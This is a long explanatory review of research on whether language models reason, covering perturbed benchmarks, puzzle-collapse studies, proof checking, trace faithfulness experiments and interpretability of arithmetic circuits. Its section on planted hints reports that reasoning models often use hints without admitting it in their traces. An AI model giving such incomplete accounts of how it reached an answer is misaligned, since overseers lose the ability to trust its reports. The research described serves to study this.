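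Later models still do best where a standard method exists. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), experts graded university-level proofs by five systems, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The systems earned nearly full marks on problems with a standard method, such as integrals that can be evaluated with the residue theorem, and did less well in discrete mathematics. But results also differed widely between closely related branches of discrete mathematics, which a simple division between standard methods and reasoning does not explain.

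### Models trained on controlled data

Outsiders don't know what commercial models were trained on, so they can't tell how unfamiliar an altered problem is to a model. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) at Arizona State University avoided this problem by training models from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter 13 places later in the alphabet, wrapping around after Z, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each training example showed two operations applied in a row, with the intermediate string included as a reasoning trace.

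Zhao and colleagues' models got every example right when the test used combinations from training. The researchers then trained models on every combination except moving a letter twice, and tested them on that one. Only 0.01% of the answers were correct, even though the written reasoning steps were correct. Other models learned to replace letters first and move one second, and were tested on the reverse order. They got every answer right even though their written steps were always wrong. The order doesn't affect the result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way, so the models could repeat the order they had learned and still be correct. Models trained on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to get back to four.

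Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" that fails outside the training distribution, the range of examples a model learned from. Their experiment does show that a model can learn particular combinations without learning to recombine their parts, and can give a correct answer alongside incorrect reasoning. But the models they tested had seen little besides those combinations. The pattern was the same for models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, so the narrow training data is a more likely cause than model size. The models quickly learned a new combination when it made up just 0.015% of the training data.

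They also prove a theorem, but it supports less than their conclusion. Let B be the worst possible error on a problem, and let Δ measure how far the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The theorem says that the expected test error is at most

training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the training set grows.

With no overlap, this upper limit is at least 2B, twice the worst possible error, so every possible error falls below it. The theorem guarantees good results only on familiar problems.

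Zhao and colleagues also found similar trends after further training two larger models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, on the letter tasks. They acknowledge that they can't measure how far a given question is from a commercial model's training data. In their real-world example, Google's Gemini reasoned correctly that 1776 was a leap year and then called it a normal year. The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* reports that GPT-5 Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro have since answered the question correctly.

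Studies of very small models are even weaker evidence about the best systems. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 600 million parameters, on questions about dates and times. They concluded that it relies heavily on pattern matching, partly because its reasoning from question to answer was only 15% consistent with its reasoning from answer back to question. However, they measured consistency by how many words the two texts shared. If two correct explanations each used 20 different words and had five in common, they would score 5/35, or 14%. The paper also gives the model's accuracy as above 70%, but its results table lists exact matches at 1.1%. If the lower figure is right, the model did hardly any correct reasoning that an altered question could disrupt.

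The results of even a flawless study of this model would not carry over to other models, because weaker models react differently to the same changes. When MATH-Perturb changed problems so that they required a different method, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 27% of its original score, while o1-mini kept 83%.

### The Illusion of Thinking

The most disputed of these tests makes problems longer while keeping the rules the same. Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, used four puzzles:

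| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n discs to another peg, one at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 |
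| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Depends on the arrangement |

"The Illusion of Thinking" compared reasoning models with their ordinary counterparts, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a reasoning trace, on puzzles of different sizes, using a simulator to check each move. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds solved almost none. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write shorter traces, although most had plenty of their 64,000-token allowance left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help, so the difficulty can't have been only in finding a method.

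Sceptics took this as confirmation of what they had long argued. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* describes it as showing that even the latest reasoning models fail to reason reliably beyond their training distribution. The most widely discussed rebuttal, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), came within days. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, correctly points out that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models got zero for failing to find one. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they reply that most models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes 11 moves.

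Lawsen's objection about output length is weaker. A puzzle with 13 discs needs 8,191 moves, and at about ten tokens a move, listing them takes about 82,000 tokens, more than the models were allowed. Shojaee and colleagues removed the puzzles with more than 12 discs for this reason. But the collapse came at about eight discs, where the full list takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that it came well before the limit. He suggests that the models chose to stop early, and one did write that it was stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. But stopping early can't explain an illegal move, and failed attempts with eight discs typically went wrong at around move 40 of 255.

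Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, and nearly all of them succeeded in a small number of trials. This shows they could produce the algorithm, but it is weak evidence of reasoning because programming textbooks have used this puzzle to teach recursion for decades.

A better objection is that a small chance of error on each move compounds over a long solution. Suppose a solver uses the right algorithm and gets each move right 99.99% of the time. With ten discs it needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and it finishes without an error about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰²³). With 15 discs it needs 32,767 moves and succeeds only about 4% of the time. A graph of these results would show a collapse, even though the solver's method and its accuracy per move stayed the same.

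The simplest form of this explanation doesn't fit Apple's results, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which take 31 moves. If that means 95% success, the same error rate per move would give it 0.95^(255/31), or about 66%, with eight discs, which take 255 moves. But almost none of the solutions in its traces for eight or more discs were correct. It could also make more than 100 correct moves with ten discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The error rate per move must therefore rise with the size of the puzzle.

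*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports a more flexible version of the idea. Its experiment kept the number of discs at ten but required longer and longer lists of moves, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy collapsed in the same way and followed the paper's predicted curve for accumulating random errors. Shojaee and colleagues had found that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose its most probable next token. This rules out random token selection as the cause, but small errors in the network's calculations could still be responsible.

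If errors accumulate, catching each one early should prevent the collapse. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) did this for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. A harness asked for one move at a time and took repeated votes until one answer led by a set margin. If each vote is right 99% of the time, mistakes are independent and there is only one wrong alternative, then with a required lead of four votes the wrong move wins about once in 96 million decisions. The whole solution then has about a 99% chance of being perfect. This shows that a model can be good at each step of a procedure that it can't complete unaided.

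The result in Apple's study that best supports pattern matching received less attention. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31 moves, but it failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11, often making a mistake by the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rarer on the web. A model that relies on approximate retrieval would be expected to fail on an unfamiliar puzzle even if it could solve a longer, familiar one. But the researchers didn't measure how often either puzzle appears in the training data. River Crossing may also be harder, because it offers more choices at each move and has stricter constraints.

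A Spanish team repeated and extended the experiments. According to The Decoder, it confirmed much of what Apple had observed but disputed the interpretation.

Bubeck, who blames Apple's results on a training quirk, told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. No published test seems to have settled this. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended the approach to nine puzzles and again describes a sharp collapse, but the newest OpenAI model it tested was GPT-5 Pro, which predates GPT-5.5. Kambhampati agrees that newer models have pushed the limit further, though unevenly. Solving larger puzzles would not by itself show whether he or Bubeck is right, because both expect the limit to move. A more useful experiment would give new models a short puzzle with invented rules and a long one with familiar rules, to see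 which they fail.

### Right answers from unintended rules

In all these tests, researchers infer a model's method from its failures, but a model can also succeed by a method they didn't intend. Beger and colleagues, at the Santa Fe Institute, studied this with 480 visual puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models usually receive the grids as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule in words, and judged whether it captured the intended idea.

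In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least frequent values and took the second smallest. This happened to give the correct output, but it depended on the arbitrary numbers that stood for colours. OpenAI's o3 got up to 77% of the outputs right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

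This result is valuable because it includes a human comparison, which GSM-Symbolic, MATH-Perturb and Apple's puzzle study all lack. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people saw coloured pictures while the models saw numbers, which make rules about numbers more likely. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those reflected shortcuts, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. An unintended rule can also come from reasoning. Claude's rule fitted every example it had seen, and finding it takes some work, but it lacks the generality that people get from thinking about objects and positions.

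When the puzzles were presented as pictures instead of numbers, o3 with programming tools produced the correct output for only 29% of them but stated the intended rule for 40%. It often understood the rule but failed to apply it, partly because it misjudged the size of the grid. A test that counted only correct answers would have overestimated o3's grasp of the concepts with numbers and underestimated it with pictures.

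### Checking every step

Proofs allow a more direct test, because a program can check whether each step follows. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on ProofGrid, a set of tasks in elementary logic. The symbols stand for nothing in particular, so knowing a lot of mathematics is little help. They compare one proof-writing task with MATH-500, a popular test that marks only final answers:

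| Model | MATH-500, final answers | ProofGrid, simple proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.0% | 94% |

These are different problems, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, three models with almost the same scores for final answers have very different scores when every step is graded, and the strongest now does about as well on steps as on answers. On harder tasks, there is still a gap. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, slightly higher than o3, but on a more difficult set of proofs it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou report rapid progress on the basic tasks, but no model could solve the hardest ones.

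Models are also much better at single steps than at whole proofs. *ProofGap* (2026) takes 280 exercises with worked solutions and asks for a formal proof of either the whole exercise or one gap in the solution. On its first attempt, the open model Kimi K3 filled 71% of the gaps but proved only 7% of the full exercises. If each full proof consisted of eight such gaps and success in each were independent, the model would prove about 6% of the exercises (0.71⁸), so accumulating errors could account for most of the difference. But the worked solution also sets the approach for a model filling a gap, while a model proving the whole exercise has to find one. The test also limited each attempt to 8,192 tokens, which particularly penalises long proofs.

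Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often write a proof containing a false step and then correctly reject the same step when they see it on its own. Neither explanation covers this. In those cases the models can recognise the mistake but don't use that ability while writing. A teacher would tell a student who did this to check their work, and a harness does much the same by sending each step back to the model for checking.

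## Whether the written steps produce the answer

In a proof-writing test, the steps are the answer, so a false step is a failure. On an ordinary problem, the answer may not depend on the written steps, and researchers have to alter the steps to find out whether it does.

### Three properties of a trace

A trace is valid if its steps follow logically from the problem and from one another. It is faithful if it correctly reports what led the model to its answer. A step is causally relevant if removing or altering it changes the answer. A trace can have any one of these properties without the other two, as when a model has to add up the first 50 odd numbers:

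| Only property | What the model does | Why the trace lacks the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Recalls 2,500 on reading the question, then writes a correct induction proof | The proof didn't lead to the answer, and spoiling it would leave the answer unchanged |
| Faithful | Copies a wrong answer, 2,450, from a note in the prompt and writes that it is doing so | Copying a note is not a derivation, and without that sentence the model would still copy it |
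| Causally relevant | Writes a row of dots and answers 2,500, but gets the answer wrong without the dots | Dots neither prove nor report anything |

Faithfulness is the hardest of the three to establish, because nobody can directly observe everything that led to an answer. Researchers therefore look mostly for inconsistencies that reveal unfaithfulness, according to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). For example, a model may give the same answer to two contradictory questions and a different argument each time.

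### Altering and deleting steps

The most direct experiment is to plant a mistake. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took problems that a model had already solved correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step, for example by changing a 2 to a 7, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. They did this with easy school word problems from GSM8K and with harder multistep arithmetic from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, followed the mistake to a wrong answer this often:

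| Planted mistake | School word problems | Hard arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Misleading statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

On the easy problems, the model usually continued as if the mistake weren't there, so it can't have needed the altered step. It usually did need that step on the hard arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern. Wrong numbers misled it about 12% of the time on the easy problems and 78% on the hard ones.

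Jia and Mu conclude that a trace starts to matter as problems become harder for the model. Their statistical analysis attributes 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and only 0.8% to the kind of mistake, but the table doesn't fit that split. The kind of mistake makes a difference of 46 percentage points on hard arithmetic, while difficulty makes a difference of only 12 points for misleading statements. A better reading is that these models depend on written numbers that they need later and can't easily recalculate.

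Other evidence also suggests that the numbers matter more than the prose. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that removing every token except numbers and symbols from models' working had little effect on performance in tasks such as multiplying five-digit numbers.

A small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 was harder to mislead on difficult problems. Across BIG-Bench Hard as a whole, it followed 16.8% of planted mistakes, compared with 40.9% for Gemma. Training in reasoning might teach models to catch errors. Alternatively, the model may already have worked out the answer before it reached the mistakes, because Jia and Mu planted them in the solution it writes after its trace.

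Larger models also write many steps that seem to have little effect. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Zhao team that trained models on strings of letters, measured this in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* They stopped the model right after a step, added the words "The final result is", and recorded the probability that it gave the same answer as after the full trace. They then slightly changed the numbers in the step and measured again, and repeated both measurements with the numbers in all the earlier steps changed.

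Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when they are not. The step is hardly necessary when the earlier steps are intact, but it carries a lot of information of its own. Its score is the average of the two effects, (0.02 + 0.40)/2 = 0.21. Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, which means the two effects add up to at most one percentage point.

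By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH, the collection of school competition problems, were decorative. The figure was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Deleting the lower-scoring half of Nemotron's steps preserved most of its accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The team also retrained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces and reports that it then used 66% fewer reasoning tokens on MATH with no loss of accuracy. But the published token counts fell from 732 to 488, a cut of only 33%.

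A step can matter even if deleting it leaves the answer unchanged. If a trace states an intermediate result three times, deleting any one copy changes nothing, but deleting all three might. A check that succeeds also leaves the answer unchanged, but it would have mattered if it had failed. Some checks, however, have no effect on the answer. When Zhao, Sun and colleagues altered the numbers earlier in a trace but left a correct check in place, models sometimes gave the wrong answer despite the check.

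MATH is also easy for today's large models, and Jia and Mu's results suggest that traces matter least on easy problems. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) proposes a better design that excludes problems the model can answer correctly without a trace.

### Starting again from a chosen sentence

Forcing an immediate answer also undervalues plans. A sentence such as "let's convert the number to decimal" can determine everything the model writes next, even though it doesn't make the answer any easier to give immediately. Once the model has done the conversion, deleting the plan does no harm, because the results are already written down.

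In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by letting the model finish. For each sentence in a trace, they generate 100 continuations that keep the sentence and 100 that start just before it. From the second set, they keep only those in which the model replaced the sentence with something different in meaning. They then compare the final answers from the two sets.

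Suppose 80% of the continuations with the sentence end in the answer 19 and 20% end in 20, while 40% of those without it end in 19 and 60% end in 20. The researchers measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. Here the divergence is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the final answer most. Calculations had the most influence under the forced-answer method, but much less under this one, apparently because an earlier plan had already determined many of them.

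In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily until its thirteenth sentence, where it switched to converting the number to decimal, and then rose sharply. The model calculated that the number is 419,430, which needs 19 bits, flagged the conflict with its earlier answer, rechecked its arithmetic and explained that leading zeros don't count. The forced-answer method does not detect the importance of the thirteenth sentence.

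This is good evidence that what a model writes can change its final answer. However, Bogdan and colleagues used only ten problems, and they chose ones that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence has the most room to make a difference. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) made a broader comparison, mostly of models with their long reasoning mode turned off, and found that wrong answers are rarely fixed from the start. Traces therefore can't usually be just a justification for an answer the model has already chosen. Kambhampati could still reply that the thirteenth sentence works by prompting approximate retrieval of a standard conversion.

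### Dots and other problems' traces

A more drastic experiment replaces the whole trace with text that has no relevant meaning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a tiny transformer with 34 million parameters on the 3SUM problem. The model receives a list of numbers and must determine whether any three of them have digits that, added separately in each position, give sums ending in zero. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of the last three numbers add up to 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and the second digits to 0 + 3 + 7 = 10.

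With lists of twelve three-digit numbers, the model scored 100% when it processed a row of dots before answering. A model trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close to guessing, even with five times as many passes through the training data. On a related task with pairs, accuracy was 93.6% with dots, 78.7% without them and 95.1% with written working.

The dots help because the network computes something at every token, whatever the token is. At each dot, it can add one pair of numbers and check whether a third cancels the sum. At the last token, it only has to check whether any of those sums was cancelled. To confirm that the network was using the dots for this sort of computation, Pfau and colleagues retrained only the final attention layer to answer after fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots, reaching 98% with about 60% of the dots.

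This result is a special case in two ways. First, the model learned to use dots only because half of its training examples spelled out the pair sums. When trained on dots alone, it stayed at about 71%, and when each step in the examples depended on the one before, it failed to learn to use dots in eight of nine runs. Second, dots can't replace written steps on inherently sequential problems. Every dot is the same, so dots can't carry a result to the next step as written numbers do. A model with dots therefore still can't solve anything outside TC⁰, the class of problems a transformer can solve when it answers immediately.

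Commercial models of the time, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, did not benefit from filler text. Some newer models do benefit, without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on adding two recalled facts from 21.1% to 24.1%, and that counting raised Kimi K2's from 27.3% to 35.6%. Filler helped only when it came after the question, which suggests that the models use it to work on the problem. These gains are small, and filler cannot replace a real trace.

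Kambhampati's group tested written steps that look more like reasoning than dots do. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The steps were traces of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program can check every line of such a trace. Some models learned from correct traces, some from traces for other mazes, and some from solutions alone.

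In September 2026, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Kambhampati, reported a similar experiment in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They used even smaller models, with 124 million parameters, and artificial school word problems that took up to 15 operations in training. The accuracy figures from the two studies look very different side by side:

| Traces in training | Mazes | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 operations | 23 operations |
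|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |
| Another problem's | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |

In the mazes, irrelevant traces helped as much as correct ones. Models trained on irrelevant traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, so they must have found the path in some other way. This result did not carry over to the word problems, where correct traces helped enormously on long problems but irrelevant traces were slightly worse than none. Puduppully and colleagues emphasise that models with irrelevant traces still answered 82% of the problems, but the comparison with no trace shows that those traces contributed nothing.

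A partly unreadable trace can still be useful. When Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace, the model never wrote a valid trace but solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as with no trace.

Even models trained only on correct traces write invalid ones when problems get harder. Among correct answers to word problems, the share with an invalid trace was 0.5% at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23. In just over half of those invalid traces, the only error was using the wrong quantity. The standard is strict, so if two quantities both equal 21, a step that uses the wrong one counts as invalid even though its result is right. Invalid steps can also lead to the right answer by luck, because all the arithmetic is modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts) and multiplying by zero wipes out earlier mistakes. A program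 that always answers zero would be right about 15% of the time.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer may make correct answers less likely to come with a valid trace. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This decline did not occur with another type of maze, where accuracy rose and validity stayed at about 98%.

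### Planted hints

None of these experiments tests whether a trace accurately describes how the model reached its answer. To test that, researchers need to know something that influenced the answer, so they ask a model the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint almost certainly influenced it, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions the hint.

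The best-known study of this kind is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Jia and Mu, the reasoning models it tested acknowledged relying on hints less than 20% of the time. Other results vary widely. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for an ordinary DeepSeek model. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study of 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. R1 may have discussed the harmful hints more often because they conflicted with its own working, while the helpful ones agreed with it.

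Training does little to encourage models to mention hints, because a reward for the final answer is the same whether or not the model discloses that it used one. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning encourages faithful traces at all.

These experiments are strong evidence that traces leave things out, but much weaker evidence that the steps in a trace do nothing. A student who sees the answer in the back of the book and then finds a sound derivation has written an incomplete account of how they got there, but the derivation may still be real work. For an open problem, the prompt usually contains no answer to copy.

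### From traces to inference

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) make the general case against reading traces as thought in their position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. They argue that there is little evidence that the prompt and trace lead to the solution "in any logically interpretable sense", which is a separate question from whether models reason as people do. They also argue that calling the text "thinking" creates false trust. In one of their group's experiments, people who saw a trace or a summary of it became more likely to accept wrong answers.

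They suggest treating the trace as a learned addition to the prompt. If T is a task and A is the added text, A is useful whenever

P(the model solves T, given T and A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone).

The inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a reader. As an example, they cite an early version of R1 that mixed English and Chinese. After DeepSeek retrained it, the model wrote more readable traces but was less accurate.

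However, the inequality holds for any helpful trace, including a chain of sound inferences, since a correct lemma also makes a proof more likely. The inequality therefore can't be evidence against reasoning. Their practical advice, to check the solution instead of trusting the trace, is right whether or not the model reasons.

A wrong trace doesn't show that no inference took place, as Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge. Pfau's network is the clearest example, because it solves 3SUM reliably while writing nothing but dots. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a case in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a multiple-choice physics question, the model gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 throughout its trace, while its written calculation arrived at 0.5 metres per second instead of 1.58. The answer didn't come from that calculation. It may have come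 from reasoning inside the network, or from memory, since the question is from a published test.

The English meaning of a trace may also fail to show how the model reaches its answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as stored information that lets a computation continue from one step to the next. A model could reliably use the tokens this way even if the sentences misdescribe what it is doing.

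A valid trace also does not show that inference took place, since a model can memorise an argument or pick up the habits of good reasoning from its training examples. Earlier researchers had noticed that models trained on the artificial word problems calculate only what the question requires, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training question asked for the last quantity in the chain, so a model could look selective just by working towards the end of the chain. Puduppully and colleagues therefore asked for other quantities. Among correct solutions to 20-operation problems, the share with unnecessary calculations rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. They take this as evidence against planning, but over 96% of the correct solutions still contained no unnecessary calculations, so the models were evidently responding to the question as well as following a habit.

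Better evidence of stepwise inference would be a valid trace combined with a final answer that changes in the right way when a step is changed. If someone changes a 31 to a 37 partway through a sum, a model that is really adding should give a total six higher. Following a planted mistake to the wrong answer can therefore be evidence of stepwise inference. Jia and Mu's hard arithmetic problems come close to such a test, but their main measure is whether the final answer was wrong, not whether it was wrong by the right amount.

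## What has been found inside the networks

Altering a trace can show that an answer depends on a written step, but not how the network gets from that step to the answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work that out from the network's internal activity. As a transformer processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates the list. Neurons do much of this updating. Each is a small unit that responds to some pattern in the list by adding to its numbers.

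Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that go with something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. A network may contain a feature without using it, so researchers suppress the feature, or replace it with another, and check whether the output changes as predicted.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. Features for Texas were active, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When the researchers suppressed them and activated features for California instead, the model answered Sacramento. If the model had only memorised the end of the sentence, there would have been no Texas step to replace. The researchers also found a shortcut operating alongside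 the two-step route, so one answer can come from both kinds of process.

### A clock with 113 hours

The most complete explanation of this kind concerns a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°. Adding 8 and 7 means turning the hand 240° from 12 and then another 210°. The total is 450°, or a full turn plus 90°, so the hand points to 3.

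The network does this without storing any angles. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 8 and 7, the cosines are −0.5 and −0.87, and the sines are −0.87 and −0.5. The identities give a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1, which are the values for 90°, or 3 on the 12-hour clock. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the result. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbour 4 scores 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

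With 113 hours, neighbours are only about 3.2° apart, and a wrong neighbour would score 0.998. The network solves this with five clocks, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as far for each hour. Each clock still has wrong answers that score 0.998, but these differ from clock to clock. On the clock with speed 35, one of them is the number that is 42 more than the correct answer. It scores only 0.29, 0.07, −0.77 and −0.47 on the other four clocks. If all five clocks count equally, its total is about 0.12, while the correct answer scores 5.

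Nanda and colleagues confirmed the explanation by intervening on the network. Its predictions were no better than guessing when they removed the five frequencies, but improved slightly when they removed everything else.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and over the first 1,400 passes through this data it memorised the answers. The clock method then formed gradually, up to about pass 9,400, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The network began to solve new pairs reliably only after that, as training removed the memorised answers. This depended on a penalty for large internal numbers, which favours compact methods. Without it or something similar, the networks never got beyond memorising.

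Anyone who tested the network on new pairs around pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, although the general method was already largely in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still describes this as the setting where researchers have tracked most completely how a mechanism forms. Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

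### Many partial rules

General-purpose language models pick up arithmetic while learning to predict text, and their methods look less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four such models, including Llama 3 8B, on problems like 226 − 68. They found neurons that each apply a partial rule. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes every number in that range a slightly more probable output.

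Several weak rules can together pick out a single number. Suppose one rule favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours 130 to 160 and a third favours answers ending in 8. Only 158, the correct answer, gets support from all three.

Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to reproduce most of Llama's arithmetic, and 91% of these neurons matched a rule the researchers could name. Disabling the neurons for one type of rule reduced accuracy on the problems it covered from 95% to about 66% on average. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules also supported the correct answer. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the problem, left almost no correct answers. The researchers conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than robust algorithms or memorization.

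There is strong evidence that these neurons matter, but their labels are less certain because the researchers chose the categories themselves and accepted a match when a neuron's strongest responses overlapped with a rule by 60%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe much the same models very differently. They studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and a slightly newer Llama on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. All three represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and on a straight line for its size. Removing this structure from GPT-J's internal activity damaged its addition about as much as removing all the activity at that point. The models appear to rotate these circles to get the sum, much as Nanda's network does.

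The two accounts overlap more than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 implements a partial rule and also detects a position on the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the circles for two numbers into those for their sum, and they accept that the clock method may be only one of several the models use. Even for two-digit addition, researchers who have examined the same neurons disagree about whether to call what they found an algorithm.

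Ordinary tests may also miss a method's limits. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a small network that could add five-digit numbers but failed on rare cases like 77,778 + 22,222, where a carry passes through four digits. A random set of sums contains very few such cases.

### What Claude did and what it said it did

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku combined estimation with exact lookup to add 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92. Another used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to look up that the sum must end in 5, and together they gave 95.

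The lookup is the same as in column addition, but the estimate takes the place of the carry. The last digits leave 85, 95 and 105 as candidates, and an estimate of 92 is closest to 95. The estimate only has to be within five of the true sum to select the right candidate.

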